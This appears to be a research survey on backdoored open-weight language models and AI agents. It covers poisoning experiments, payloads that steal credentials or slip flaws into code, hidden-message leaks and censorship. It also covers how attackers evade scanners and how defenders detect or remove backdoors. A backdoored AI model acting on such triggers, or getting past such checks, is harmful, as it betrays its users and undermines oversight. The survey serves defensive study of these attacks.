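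The team then trained the 4B model another 161 times to find how many poisoned examples the attack needs. They counted a backdoor as working if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when poison made up nearly half of the training set, and success became common from about 1,000. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training set. But the threshold was at least three times the 250 examples that sufficed in those experiments, which suggests that the number needed depends on the behaviour and the kind of training.

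Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although standard measurements during training looked almost the same. An attacker can train several models and publish the one whose backdoor works best. Too much poison made many backdoors easy to catch because they fired too often without the trigger. Of the 27 working backdoors with the most poison, 20 fired on more than 2% of requests that lacked the trigger, compared with 5 of the other 36.

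These results come from two small models in one family, with one trigger and one fixed payload. The model read the date from its instructions, so leaving the date out would keep this trigger from activating. The success rate counts commands the model issued, and the storage address did not exist. A real theft would also need credentials within the agent's reach and a network that allows the upload. A model that uploads the same thing on nearly every request is also easy to notice. Pallakonda and colleagues detected their own backdoor in several ways, including with a program that checks each command before it runs.

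### Choosing what to steal

The disloyal employee in Kaplan's comparison would wait until there was something worth taking, whereas a date alone triggered SilentCall's models. Kaplan's own model, which has 0.5 billion weights and emails out confidential drug research, is more selective. The topic itself triggers it, so the researcher sets it off by doing ordinary work. The destination address is stored in its weights, so nobody has to type it. Kaplan used only about 200 examples, far fewer than SilentCall needed. But he calls the model deliberately weak and reports no success rate, so his demonstration illustrates the attack without showing that it works reliably.

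Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, describe a more careful attacker, who publishes a model for a particular group, such as people who stream video games, and trains it to react when several ordinary words from that field appear together in a question. The agent then looks up what it has stored about the user, such as name, location and contact details. It encodes this information and sends it out inside what looks like a web search, while still giving the user a helpful answer.

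The search goes to the attacker's server, which can reply. If the attacker still lacks the user's location, the server might return a true remark about how connection speeds vary by region, which prompts the agent to ask where the user lives. Blocking the agent from sending email would not stop this attack, because the data leaves through the search tool.

Longer tasks are harder for an attacker because the backdoor must not disrupt the many steps an agent takes when it works on a codebase for an hour. *Kerkoporta* (2026) trained backdoored coding agents for such tasks, with several payloads that targeted different kinds of security. The poisoning made the agents worse at their ordinary work, but later reinforcement learning restored their skill without weakening the backdoors. An attacker may therefore be able to reverse the drop in quality before publishing the model.

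A small backdoored model can misuse its tools almost every time when the cue is simple and the command is fixed. There is less evidence that a backdoored model can judge when to act and adapt the theft to what it finds. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* does not establish whether such adaptive payloads can survive later training as well as a memorised command does.

### What a backdoor costs

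Planting a backdoor does not take much computing power. Training the SilentCall backdoor took 25 minutes for the 4B model and 30 minutes for the 8B model on four data-centre graphics processors. Kaplan trained his backdoor on a desktop computer.

Security companies report that their own attacks took similar effort. Goldberg's *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes how Chaos Labs trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights to collect passwords and the record of the session whenever the user made a certain harmless-sounding request. According to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the security firm ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on a model with 7 billion weights that stole credentials when it ran inside a coding agent. Security companies have a reason to make attacks look easy, and Goldberg gives no success rate. But their figures are similar to SilentCall's,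 so the low cost is believable.

In *TrojanMaxxing* (November 2026), Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues used AI agents to add backdoors to models without any training. They gave agents running Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Mythos 5.2 a model's weights and asked for a backdoor. The agents studied how the model processed images, designed a pattern too faint for a person to see, and changed at most 0.023% of the model's weights so that the pattern would control its output. Each completed run cost about $10 to $29 in AI agent fees, excluding the graphics processor. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one run.

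Three of the models screened images for harmful content. With the hidden pattern added, they passed 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have rejected. Two others answered questions about documents, and the pattern made them output the attacker's chosen text in 78% to 100% of cases. Their accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

The experiment shows that an attacker needs less expertise than before, because the AI agent works out which weights to change. It doesn't show that $29 buys a model that steals passwords, because none of these models had tools. A model without tools can also cause losses if other software acts on its output. A company that pays invoices automatically could send money to the wrong account if a backdoored model misread the account number. Dabholkar and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Google's Gemini edited a small language model to give a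 chosen reply to a harmless question about the weather.

Another backdoor, called BadEngram, became public in October 2026, according to *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (The Datatech Times, 2026), which is based on Pillar Security's own announcement.

These prices don't include the attacker's hardest task, which is getting people to use the model. Some users already download altered weights from strangers. Makers of "abliterated" models find the pattern in the weights that produces a refusal and subtract it, so the model can no longer refuse requests. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes ProjectDiscovery as calling this the most popular reason to download modified weights without checking them. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. Individuals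 uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads.

All of these files differ from the originals by design, so a difference alone is not suspicious. An attacker could add a backdoor during the same edit. These numbers are not evidence that anyone has, but they do show that an unknown publisher can reach a large audience.

### Laboratory models and real ones

Researchers built all of these backdoors themselves, in small models, and tested them under conditions they had chosen. The experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues is still a fair imitation of an attack by a malicious publisher, who would have the same control over training. The limitation matters more for poisoned public text, because an attacker has to get documents past a developer's filters, and the 92.7% result required about half a million documents.

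The small size of the tested models is only partly reassuring. Many people run models with 8 billion weights or fewer on their own machines, so the tested sizes are realistic for laptops. The available evidence suggests that larger models are more dangerous. Pretraining backdoors became stronger with size, and Souly and colleagues note that Hubinger's team found backdoors more likely to persist in large models. No one has shown the same for a hidden tool call in a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

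There is more reason to doubt the test conditions, because SilentCall's test conversations came from the same process as its training conversations. Real users write different instructions, connect different tools and run quantized copies of the weights, and any of these differences might weaken a backdoor. But an attacker doesn't need a 99.6% success rate. A model that steals one password in a hundred attempts could still be worth publishing if thousands of people used it.

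None of these studies reports a confirmed case of someone training a backdoor into a widely used model, and Semgrep knew of none as of July 2026. The headline about BadEngram does not establish a real case, because a security company's announcement would not by itself prove that an attacker had planted anything. Researchers have found malware in model files, but nobody trained it into the weights.

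The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. Banerjee makes this point about sabotage in general in a post for the compute policy team of the think tank IAPS, arguing that victims don't like to admit that someone compromised their systems, attackers have no reason to advertise, and the best operations stay secret. A backdoored model would also be easy to overlook, because a firm that discovered a stolen password would probably suspect a phishing email or a careless employee first, and few would think to examine the model.

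The experiments justify caution about permissions. If a user gives an unfamiliar fine-tune access to passwords and the internet, a good benchmark score and months of correct work are very weak evidence of what it will do when a trigger appears. But the fact that backdoors can stay hidden is not evidence that attacks have happened, or that popular models probably contain backdoors.

One well-documented case would settle whether backdoored models take harmful actions with tools outside the laboratory. Investigators would need to publish the exact model file and show that a particular trigger repeatedly causes the harmful action, even with a clean chat template and clean software, and that the same trigger does not affect the original model it was built from. Even then, the behavior could be an accident of training. Evidence that the model uploads data to an attacker's address, or the poisoned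 training data itself, would be much better evidence of intent.

Proving that popular models are clean is far harder, because testers may always have missed the trigger. Researchers would need a test that finds backdoors it was not designed to detect, and would need to run it on the most-downloaded models and their many modified copies. Records of the commands that agents issue on thousands of ordinary machines would also help. They could expose a backdoor that had already been triggered, but not one set for a future date.

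## What a backdoored model can do on an offline machine

An air-gapped machine has no connection to any outside network, which stops the thefts described in the previous section. SilentCall's models would still issue their upload command, but it would fail, and the error might alert the user. An agent that hides personal details in a web search could not reach a search engine.

The air gap also stops the attacker from controlling the model remotely, whether by sending a trigger, seeing what the model has found or supplying a new program for it to run. Everything the backdoor does has to be in the weights before they reach the machine, so the attacker has to guess what the user will be doing.

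Much of an offline model's output later leaves the machine, when programmers release the code or analysts send out their reports. The air gap does not check this output.

### Code that the user later ships

In February 2025, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* used BadSeek, an altered Qwen coding model with 7 billion weights, to challenge the common view that downloaded models pose little risk because they can run offline. BadSeek writes normal code, except that its web pages include a tag that loads a script from an outside address. Only the model's first layer differs from the original. It encodes the user's instructions as if they included a request for the tag, and the later layers carry them out. The post gives examples but no success rate.

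On an offline machine the tag does nothing, because the browser cannot fetch the script. The harm starts when someone puts the page on a public website, where the script runs in every visitor's browser. Code review might catch a stray tag, but according to the post, a payload can be as small as one wrong character in a software package's name.

In July 2026, the security company AISLE published a more systematic test, *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, in which Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models, with 8 to 117 billion weights, to repair security holes. When the faulty file belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models also added a line that printed a harmless message. All five added the line in every one of 613 kernel repairs and in none of 328 other repairs, though zero cases in 328 is compatible with a true rate of up to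 about 1%. They always fixed the original hole correctly. Of the kernel repairs, 463 were to four files that Mada had kept out of the training data.

If a fixed phrase triggers a backdoor, a defender can search prompts for words that don't belong. That search would find nothing odd with Mada's models, because their trigger is code from the Linux kernel. The models infer the code's origin from many small cues, such as file paths and coding style, that are all normal in kernel programming. Code from other operating systems' kernels did not trigger the backdoor.

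This kind of trigger works well against an offline target because nobody has to deliver it, but it is easier to set off in testing than a secret phrase. A team that works on the Linux kernel would activate this backdoor with its first realistic test. Mada advises firms to test models in the settings an attacker would most want to target.

Such a test helps only if the team recognises the payload, and a printed message is much easier to notice than a missing security check. Mada says a model could learn to add complex vulnerabilities but did not demonstrate this. The models in *Sleeper Agents* wrote code with real security holes, though their trigger was simpler. AISLE sells security tools for offline networks, so it benefits if customers worry about this threat.

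### Slanted and missing answers

Political censorship is the best-documented case of a widely used model whose weights work against some of its users. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (*R1dacted*, 2025) studied DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025 with 671 billion weights. They collected questions on subjects that censors had removed from the Chinese internet and dropped any that one of three other models flagged as harmful. They then kept the roughly 10,030 questions that R1 refused or answered with a stock reply.

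That collection can't show how often R1 censors, because the team chose the questions because they were censored. So they generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics, and more than 90% of the questions on 86 of them.

In the larger collection, 97.3% of the censored answers were stock statements favourable to China, which R1 gave without its usual written reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rarely refused outright, but its answers left out material that had appeared in its reasoning. Such omissions are harder to notice than stock statements, because a user who sees only the final answer would not know that anything was missing.

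Running the model locally helps a little. Naseh and colleagues found that the official web chatbots for DeepSeek and Qwen blocked many questions that the downloaded models answered. They also recovered full answers to 97.86% of the censored questions by prompting R1 to begin its reasoning, and saw no censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate sensitive articles. Someone running a local copy can therefore undo much of the slant, but only if they know it exists.

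Few people have hardware that can run R1's 671 billion weights, but DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's answers. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in at most 0.3% of the smaller models' replies. That figure may be too low, because *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* cites earlier work that found a much higher rate than its own in some of these small models.

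The pattern extends beyond DeepSeek. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared ten models and found that the Chinese ones were more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. The gap appeared even among open-weight models, but the experiments could not separate the effect of the weights from that of the hosting service.

Political training may also affect tasks that have nothing to do with politics. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike describes a test of the raw R1 weights, without the filters in DeepSeek's app. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 versions of an irrelevant remark about who the program was for, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

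With no added remark in the prompt, 19% of the programs R1 wrote were vulnerable. When the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it works out to 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning.

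The Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own. The model wrote 250 programs for each version of the remark, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 without a remark. With 121 versions, a few gaps of that size would appear by chance. But CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure. Another language model graded the programs, with 91% accuracy on the 85 that a person also checked. Grading errors would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, unless the political words also influenced the grader.

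CrowdStrike, which sells security software, thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for this may have taught R1 to associate certain groups with bad things. Mentioning those groups in a prompt could then make its work worse in general, a kind of side effect researchers call emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike has not tested this explanation, but it is plausible enough that the study should not count as evidence of a deliberate backdoor. Whatever the cause, the user gets the same insecure code, even on an offline machine.

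### Secrets that leave later

Private data can also leave an offline machine inside something its owner releases. Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on confidential examples without a network connection, and uses it to run a public chatbot. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* that whoever supplied the original model could recover many of the questions in the firm's training data.

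The supplier trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by reciting questions from its training data. After the firm fine-tunes the model on its own questions, the same instruction makes the model recite those instead. In tests with 5,000 private examples, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word. It recovered 94.9% when the attacker knew every opening word and how many questions began with each. The backdoor did not lower the models' scores on general benchmarks.

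The attacker must be able to send prompts to the finished model and read its answers, but doesn't need the firm's weights or access to its network. If the model stays on an isolated machine that only employees use, the supplier cannot collect anything without an insider's help. The attack also takes many queries. Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,000 answers for each opening word they kept, so 50 opening words would require 100,000 answers. A public service that monitored or limited its traffic might notice the attack.

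Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they investigated was satisfactory, but one of their experiments suggests a simple precaution, which is to fine-tune a model to predict only the answers in a firm's data rather than both the questions and the answers. When the team trained a backdoored model this way, the average overlap between its output and the real questions fell from 29.8% to 5.2%. A model without the backdoor had an overlap of 13.4%. This precaution protects only the questions, and the team did not try to recover the answers.

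Whether a firm already takes this precaution may depend on how it formats its data. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a common fine-tuning tool, the software ignores the questions by default if the prompts and completions are separate. If the data consists of whole conversations, the firm has to turn on a setting to ignore the questions.

Published text can leak secrets as well. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 8 billion weights that were fine-tuned to hide a short secret from the prompt in the wording of an ordinary answer. The researchers divided the vocabulary into two groups, one for 0 and the other for 1, so each token carried one bit. A four-letter secret takes 4 × 8 = 32 bits, or 32 tokens. An attacker who knows the groups can read the secret from a company report or an email without contacting the machine that produced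 it.

The best model hid the whole secret 87.4% of the time on tasks it had seen in training and 56.1% on unfamiliar ones. The method has serious limits. The prompts clearly labelled the secret, which was only four letters long, shorter than most passwords. Readers who knew that some texts contained hidden messages classified about 80% of the texts correctly. Paraphrasing the text disrupts the message, and after further training on about 1,500 clean examples, the models no longer transmitted any complete secret.

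In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) address a warning to institutions that rely on air gaps. They made the hidden messages harder for a defender to decode. Their 70-billion-parameter model hid the full secret at most 19% of the time, but it had far less training than their smaller models, so the low rate does not show that large models resist the attack. For now, the method poses little risk to a firm that rewrites a model's text before publishing it.

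### Damage to local files

Kaplan notes that agents write files, which they can do without a network. Researchers do not appear to have measured how reliably a backdoored agent would destroy or alter files on an offline machine. SilentCall suggests that an agent could do so very reliably, because nothing in the paper's training method depends on what the command does. Unlike an upload, a command to delete files would also work offline.

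The agent can damage only the files it has permission to change, and backups can restore the ones it deletes. Small changes are more dangerous than deletions. If the agent alters a few figures in a spreadsheet, months of backups may contain the wrong figures before anyone notices.

A thief gains nothing by destroying data, so the threat of destruction would mainly come from someone who wants to harm the owner. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical in which a government plants a backdoored model, a foreign adversary later uses it inside an air-gapped military system, and the model sabotages a uranium enrichment plant. This scenario is speculative, but an air gap would help least here because the model and its target are on the same side of the gap.

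Many offline machines are offline only some of the time. An agent on a disconnected laptop could write a small program that waits for the owner to reconnect and then sends out the stolen files, so being offline would delay the theft by only a few hours.

The table shows how an air gap affects each of these harms.

| Harm | Effect of an air gap | What the harm still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate theft of data over the network | Stops it | A connection |
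| New instructions or programs from the attacker | Stops them | A connection |
| Theft by a program the agent leaves behind | Delays it | The machine to reconnect |
| Recovery of private fine-tuning questions | Delays it | Outsiders who can query the finished model |
| Secrets hidden in the model's wording | Delays them | Someone to release the text largely unedited |
| Flawed code that loads something from the internet | Delays the damage | Someone to run it on a connected machine |
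| Other flawed code | Leaves it untouched | Someone to use the code |
| Slanted or missing answers | Leaves them untouched | A reader who relies on them |
| Damage to local files | Leaves it untouched | An agent with permission to change the files |

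## Whether a backdoor can be found or removed before use

Kaplan and Rescorla distrust downloaded weights because nobody can check them. A reliable test would remove much of that worry, since users could scan a downloaded model before giving it any tools. Ordinary testing can't rule out a backdoor, because a tester can't try every possible trigger. Researchers therefore look for other signs of a backdoor. The model may have memorised the training examples that created the backdoor, its internal calculations may differ from those of a related model without one, or the backdoored behaviour may occasionally appear without the trigger.

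### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

Microsoft, which sells security software, has built a scanner that exploits memorisation. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) argues that a practical scanner cannot assume anything about the trigger or the payload. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains how the scanner works.

The scanner starts by getting the model to leak its training data. It feeds the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, so the model generates the message itself. A backdoored model often reproduces one of the training examples that created the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for picking the next token.

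It then looks for strings that recur in the 510 samples, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar samples, takes the largest group, and keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of its samples. A trigger should be among these fragments because every poisoned example contained it.

The third step narrows down the candidates. The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few general prompts, and computes a score:

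score = *a* × attention + *b* × entropy + *c* × divergence

A low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it reads the rest of the prompt. Backdoored models draw very little on a real trigger, as if they were processing it separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. A trigger usually lowers entropy because the model has a particular payload to produce. The divergence term is based on the probability the model still gives to its normal answer, which falls when a trigger is present.

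Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. If one of them makes the model give nearly the same answer to 24 unrelated questions, the scanner flags the model. For models that write code, it instead uses a standard program to count security holes, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The payload was a fixed sentence in 41 of these models, and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). In three of the five it missed, it picked out part of the payload instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the fragments it kept. The remaining six models wrote insecure code, and the scanner detected five, although in one case the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger. It raised no false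 alarms on 13 clean models.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, just one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact triggers.

These are good results for a method that starts with only the model's files, but they also depend on some knowledge of the payload. The last step needs a way to measure the payload, and the team wrote one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. They also changed *a* and *b* between the two tasks. A hidden tool call like SilentCall's would probably need a third measure, which a defender would have to think of in advance. The published results for clean models cover only the repeated-sentence measure.

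The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked this on a model they had trained to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user spoke enthusiastically about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts it wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. In Bullwinkel's models, by contrast, the average share of leaked samples that contained the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and task.

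This test used plain sampling from one model rather than Microsoft's scanner, so it doesn't show that the scanner would have failed. But there are two reasons to expect the scanner to struggle with the Harry Potter model. The trigger appeared in about 5% of that model's training examples, compared with half of those for Bullwinkel's fixed-sentence models, and a model is more likely to recite text that appeared more often in its training. The Harry Potter trigger is also an attitude that people can express in many ways, so there may be no recurring string to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method is mainly for fixed triggers.

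### What an alarm is worth

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flags a share *p* of clean models, the chance that 13 of them all pass is (1 − *p*)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit:

(1 − *p*)¹³ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.21

The true false-positive rate could therefore be as high as about 21%. It is probably much lower, because a candidate triggers an alarm only if it greatly changes the model's behaviour, but the test cannot confirm this.

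Even a low rate causes problems when backdoors are rare. Nobody knows how common they are, so suppose for illustration that 1 model in 10,000 has one, that the scanner catches 88% of them, and that it wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Out of a million models, 100 are backdoored and the scanner catches 88. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean ones, which is 9,999. The share of flagged models that are really backdoored is

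88 ÷ (88 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Even if a scanner caught all 100, just under 1% of its alarms would be correct. For half to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000. To show with the same 95% confidence that the rate is even below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need to scan about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm.

A scan is more useful for checking a model that a firm already has reason to suspect than for searching a whole hub. If 1 in 10 suspected models is backdoored, then out of 1,000 the scanner would catch 88 of the 100 backdoored models and wrongly flag 9 clean ones, so about 91% of the flagged models would be backdoored. Microsoft's scanner has an advantage here because each alarm comes with a candidate trigger that an analyst can test.

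A clean result also lowers the chance that a model is backdoored, in the first example from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 82,500. But this assumes that the scanner catches 88% of all backdoors, and that rate has been shown only for the simple kind it was built to find.

### Comparing the suspect with a trusted model

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method requires a public model that the defender trusts, ideally from the same family as the suspect model. It doesn't need memorised text or a fixed trigger. The defender runs both models on thousands of ordinary prompts and fine-tunes the trusted one until its activations (the numbers it computes inside each layer) match the suspect's. Because the ordinary prompts don't set off the backdoor, the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect on ordinary text without learning the backdoor.

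The defender then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and adds up the differences between their activations, layer by layer, without needing the suspect model to generate any text. The total should be small for most prompts and large where the suspect model does something its imitator never learned.

The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts on each suspect model. For the Harry Potter model, prompts about the books scored 6.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither kind sets off the backdoor. These results matter because a defender who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to test it exactly but might well test something similar.

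The method ranked the relevant groups much higher than chance would for all eight backdoored models. It scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking, while random orderings averaged 0.16 to 0.31. It also picked up political censorship in the Chinese model Qwen2.5, though the signal was weaker than for the backdoors. When the trusted model came from a different family, the scores for two of the backdoors fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48.

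The method produces a ranking, and a person has to read the top prompts and work out what they have in common. It is not expected to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics. The team also included a few groups they knew were close to a trigger, which makes the test somewhat easier than a real audit. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

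Haselhorst and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot hide from the method without ruining the backdoor. They retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for differing from the trusted model. At one setting, the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from 1st to 31st place in the method's ranking, but the backdoor fired on only 48% of the prompts meant to trigger it and on 8% of those that were not.

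A thief could still profit from a 48% success rate, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss the clue. The team tested this evasion on only one backdoor and calls the analysis preliminary.

If the suspect model is a fine-tune of a public model, a defender can also compare it with the original. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-weight model. Each method turns the difference between the two models into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top. The best method, which compares weights, put a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

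An attacker can defeat each kind of comparison. Methods that compare activations or outputs look for a faint trace that the backdoor leaves on ordinary text, and an attacker can train the model not to leave one. Methods that compare weights still work in that case, but they fail if the attacker rearranges the model's internal units, which changes the positions of the weights without changing the model's behavior. No single method worked against both tricks. A defender could run both kinds of comparison, but an attacker could presumably combine the tricks too.

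Petrowitsch and colleagues scored the methods using a telltale word they had chosen in advance, which a real auditor wouldn't have. They also trained clean models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger just as high in the clean models, so its ranking showed what a model had learned to recognize during fine-tuning, not whether the trigger was dangerous.

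*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a small experiment with a similar limitation. Kumar searched a model with 360 million weights for a pattern in the activation differences that appears only when the trigger does. The scoring flagged the top 5% of 2,500 inputs, or 125. With the best pattern, all 125 contained the trigger. That was only a quarter of the 500 triggered inputs, but it was the most that flagging 125 inputs could catch. The more serious problem is that Kumar picked the best pattern by checking which inputs contained the trigger, which a defender doesn't know.

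All fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so Pallakonda and colleagues tested whether their poisoned SilentCall models had changed more than clean fine-tunes made in the same way. They had, by a factor of 2.2 for the 4B model and 1.5 for the 8B model. But the clean 8B fine-tune had changed about four times as much as the poisoned 4B one, so no fixed threshold would work. The defender has to train a clean fine-tune for each suspect model, and needs the publisher's training recipe to do it, which a dishonest publisher can misstate.

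### Provoking the hidden behaviour

A less demanding approach is to raise the temperature in the software that runs the model. Raising this setting makes the software choose improbable tokens more often. Pallakonda and colleagues gave their poisoned models ordinary requests, without the trigger, at increasing temperatures. At the lowest temperature, the 8B model with the basic backdoor tried to upload credentials on 0.6% of requests. At a temperature of 2.0, it did so on 4.1%, and the 4B version did so on 3.0%. The clean fine-tuned model never did so in 12,000 runs.

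At a rate of 3%, a hundred requests have a 95% chance of producing at least one upload (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), so a user could run this test at home, but recognising the payload would be difficult. The team searched for the exact command they had planted, whereas a user would need a program that detects any dangerous command. The program the team built to monitor agents also flags 16% of harmless commands when used alone, so false alarms would outnumber uploads that occur at a rate of 3% or 4%. The team has not tested this program with the repeated requests.

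Defenders can also try possible triggers one by one. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, for testing such methods. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows what harm to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. One of their methods adds each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the harmful behaviour appears.

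The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the team had put the trigger among the candidates and knew where in the prompt it belonged, which made it easier to find. The method also works only for very short triggers, since even a four-token phrase like Khilar's has far too many possible combinations to test.

The team also tried adjusting a string step by step to make the harmful behaviour more likely. This never found a trigger, but it did find jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave even though nobody planted them. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a blog post on the same project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a third method recovered the trigger 42% of the time. This method measures how sharply each candidate trigger disconnects the model's behaviour from the weights that normally produce its refusals.

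Many of the backdoored models had become easy to jailbreak in general. In one model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label. This is a useful warning sign even if the defender never finds the trigger, but it may only show that the backdoor was crude. Hughes and colleagues also suggest checking for unusual scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark, where some of their models differed from clean fine-tunes by up to 10 points. SilentCall's poisoned 8B model differed by only 0.3 points, so a normal score doesn't rule out a backdoor.

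The blog post argues that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. A model that switches to Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:" has something much like a trigger and a payload, but the behaviour is harmless. Models have so many harmless behaviours of this kind that a search for any conditional behaviour would return far too many results. The blog post's claim is slightly too strong, since Haselhorst's method points to suspicious topics without being told what to look for. But a person still has to decide whether the behaviour is harmful, and Microsoft's scanner needs a measure of harm for its final step.

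Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that a backdoor's trigger can be a particular tool, a set of permissions, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. Tests in a chat window may therefore miss a trigger that the model will meet as an agent. A firm should test a model with the tools and instructions it plans to use, but with fake credentials and no access to a real network.

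### What a government programme concluded

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, began funding work on this problem in 2020, first for image recognition and other kinds of AI and later for language models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), compares the two main approaches that emerged. Statistical analysis of the weights is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Working backwards to find the trigger takes much more computing power and was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

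The programme also found that models develop weaknesses nobody planted. An image model whose training pictures always show cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise cows, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a backdoor. Such a weakness is a real problem, but detecting one with a scanner doesn't show that anyone sabotaged the model.

Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for these models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks later, avoids part of this problem by using the model to generate candidate triggers, but it does not solve the problem of abstract triggers. Haselhorst's method makes some progress on abstract triggers,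 in models that are small by current standards.

### Removing a backdoor

Training a model further on good examples can remove some hidden behaviours, even if the user doesn't know whether the model is backdoored. This worked on the hidden messages in *TrojanStego*, but the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived much more thorough safety training. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether a model's hidden behaviour is the kind that further training removes.

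Another approach is to delete parts of the model, hoping that the backdoor occupies a small area while general ability is spread throughout. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues tried this on backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. Removing half of the attention heads, which relate tokens to one another, cut the backdoors' average success rate from about 21% to 10%. Removing half of another kind of layer cut it to 7%. In both cases the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge.

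The method worked less well on backdoors that made the model's tone hostile. Removing half of the parts lowered their success rate from 46% to about 26%, but reduced general ability by about the same proportion as before. When the team removed 90%, the models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test, but the hostile tone still appeared on 61% to 81% of triggered prompts.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, add their own backdoors to the suspect model. This is meant to make the unknown backdoor cluster with the known ones, so that a defender can remove them all together. The researchers report that the method works across different types of backdoor. If it also works against attackers who know about it, it would be more practical than deleting half the model, because the defender doesn't need to find the trigger first.

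A researcher who planted a backdoor can use the trigger to check that it is gone. Users do not know the trigger, so they cannot run this check, whichever removal method they use. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, partly because defenders cannot be certain that a treated model is clean.

### Backdoors that no test can find

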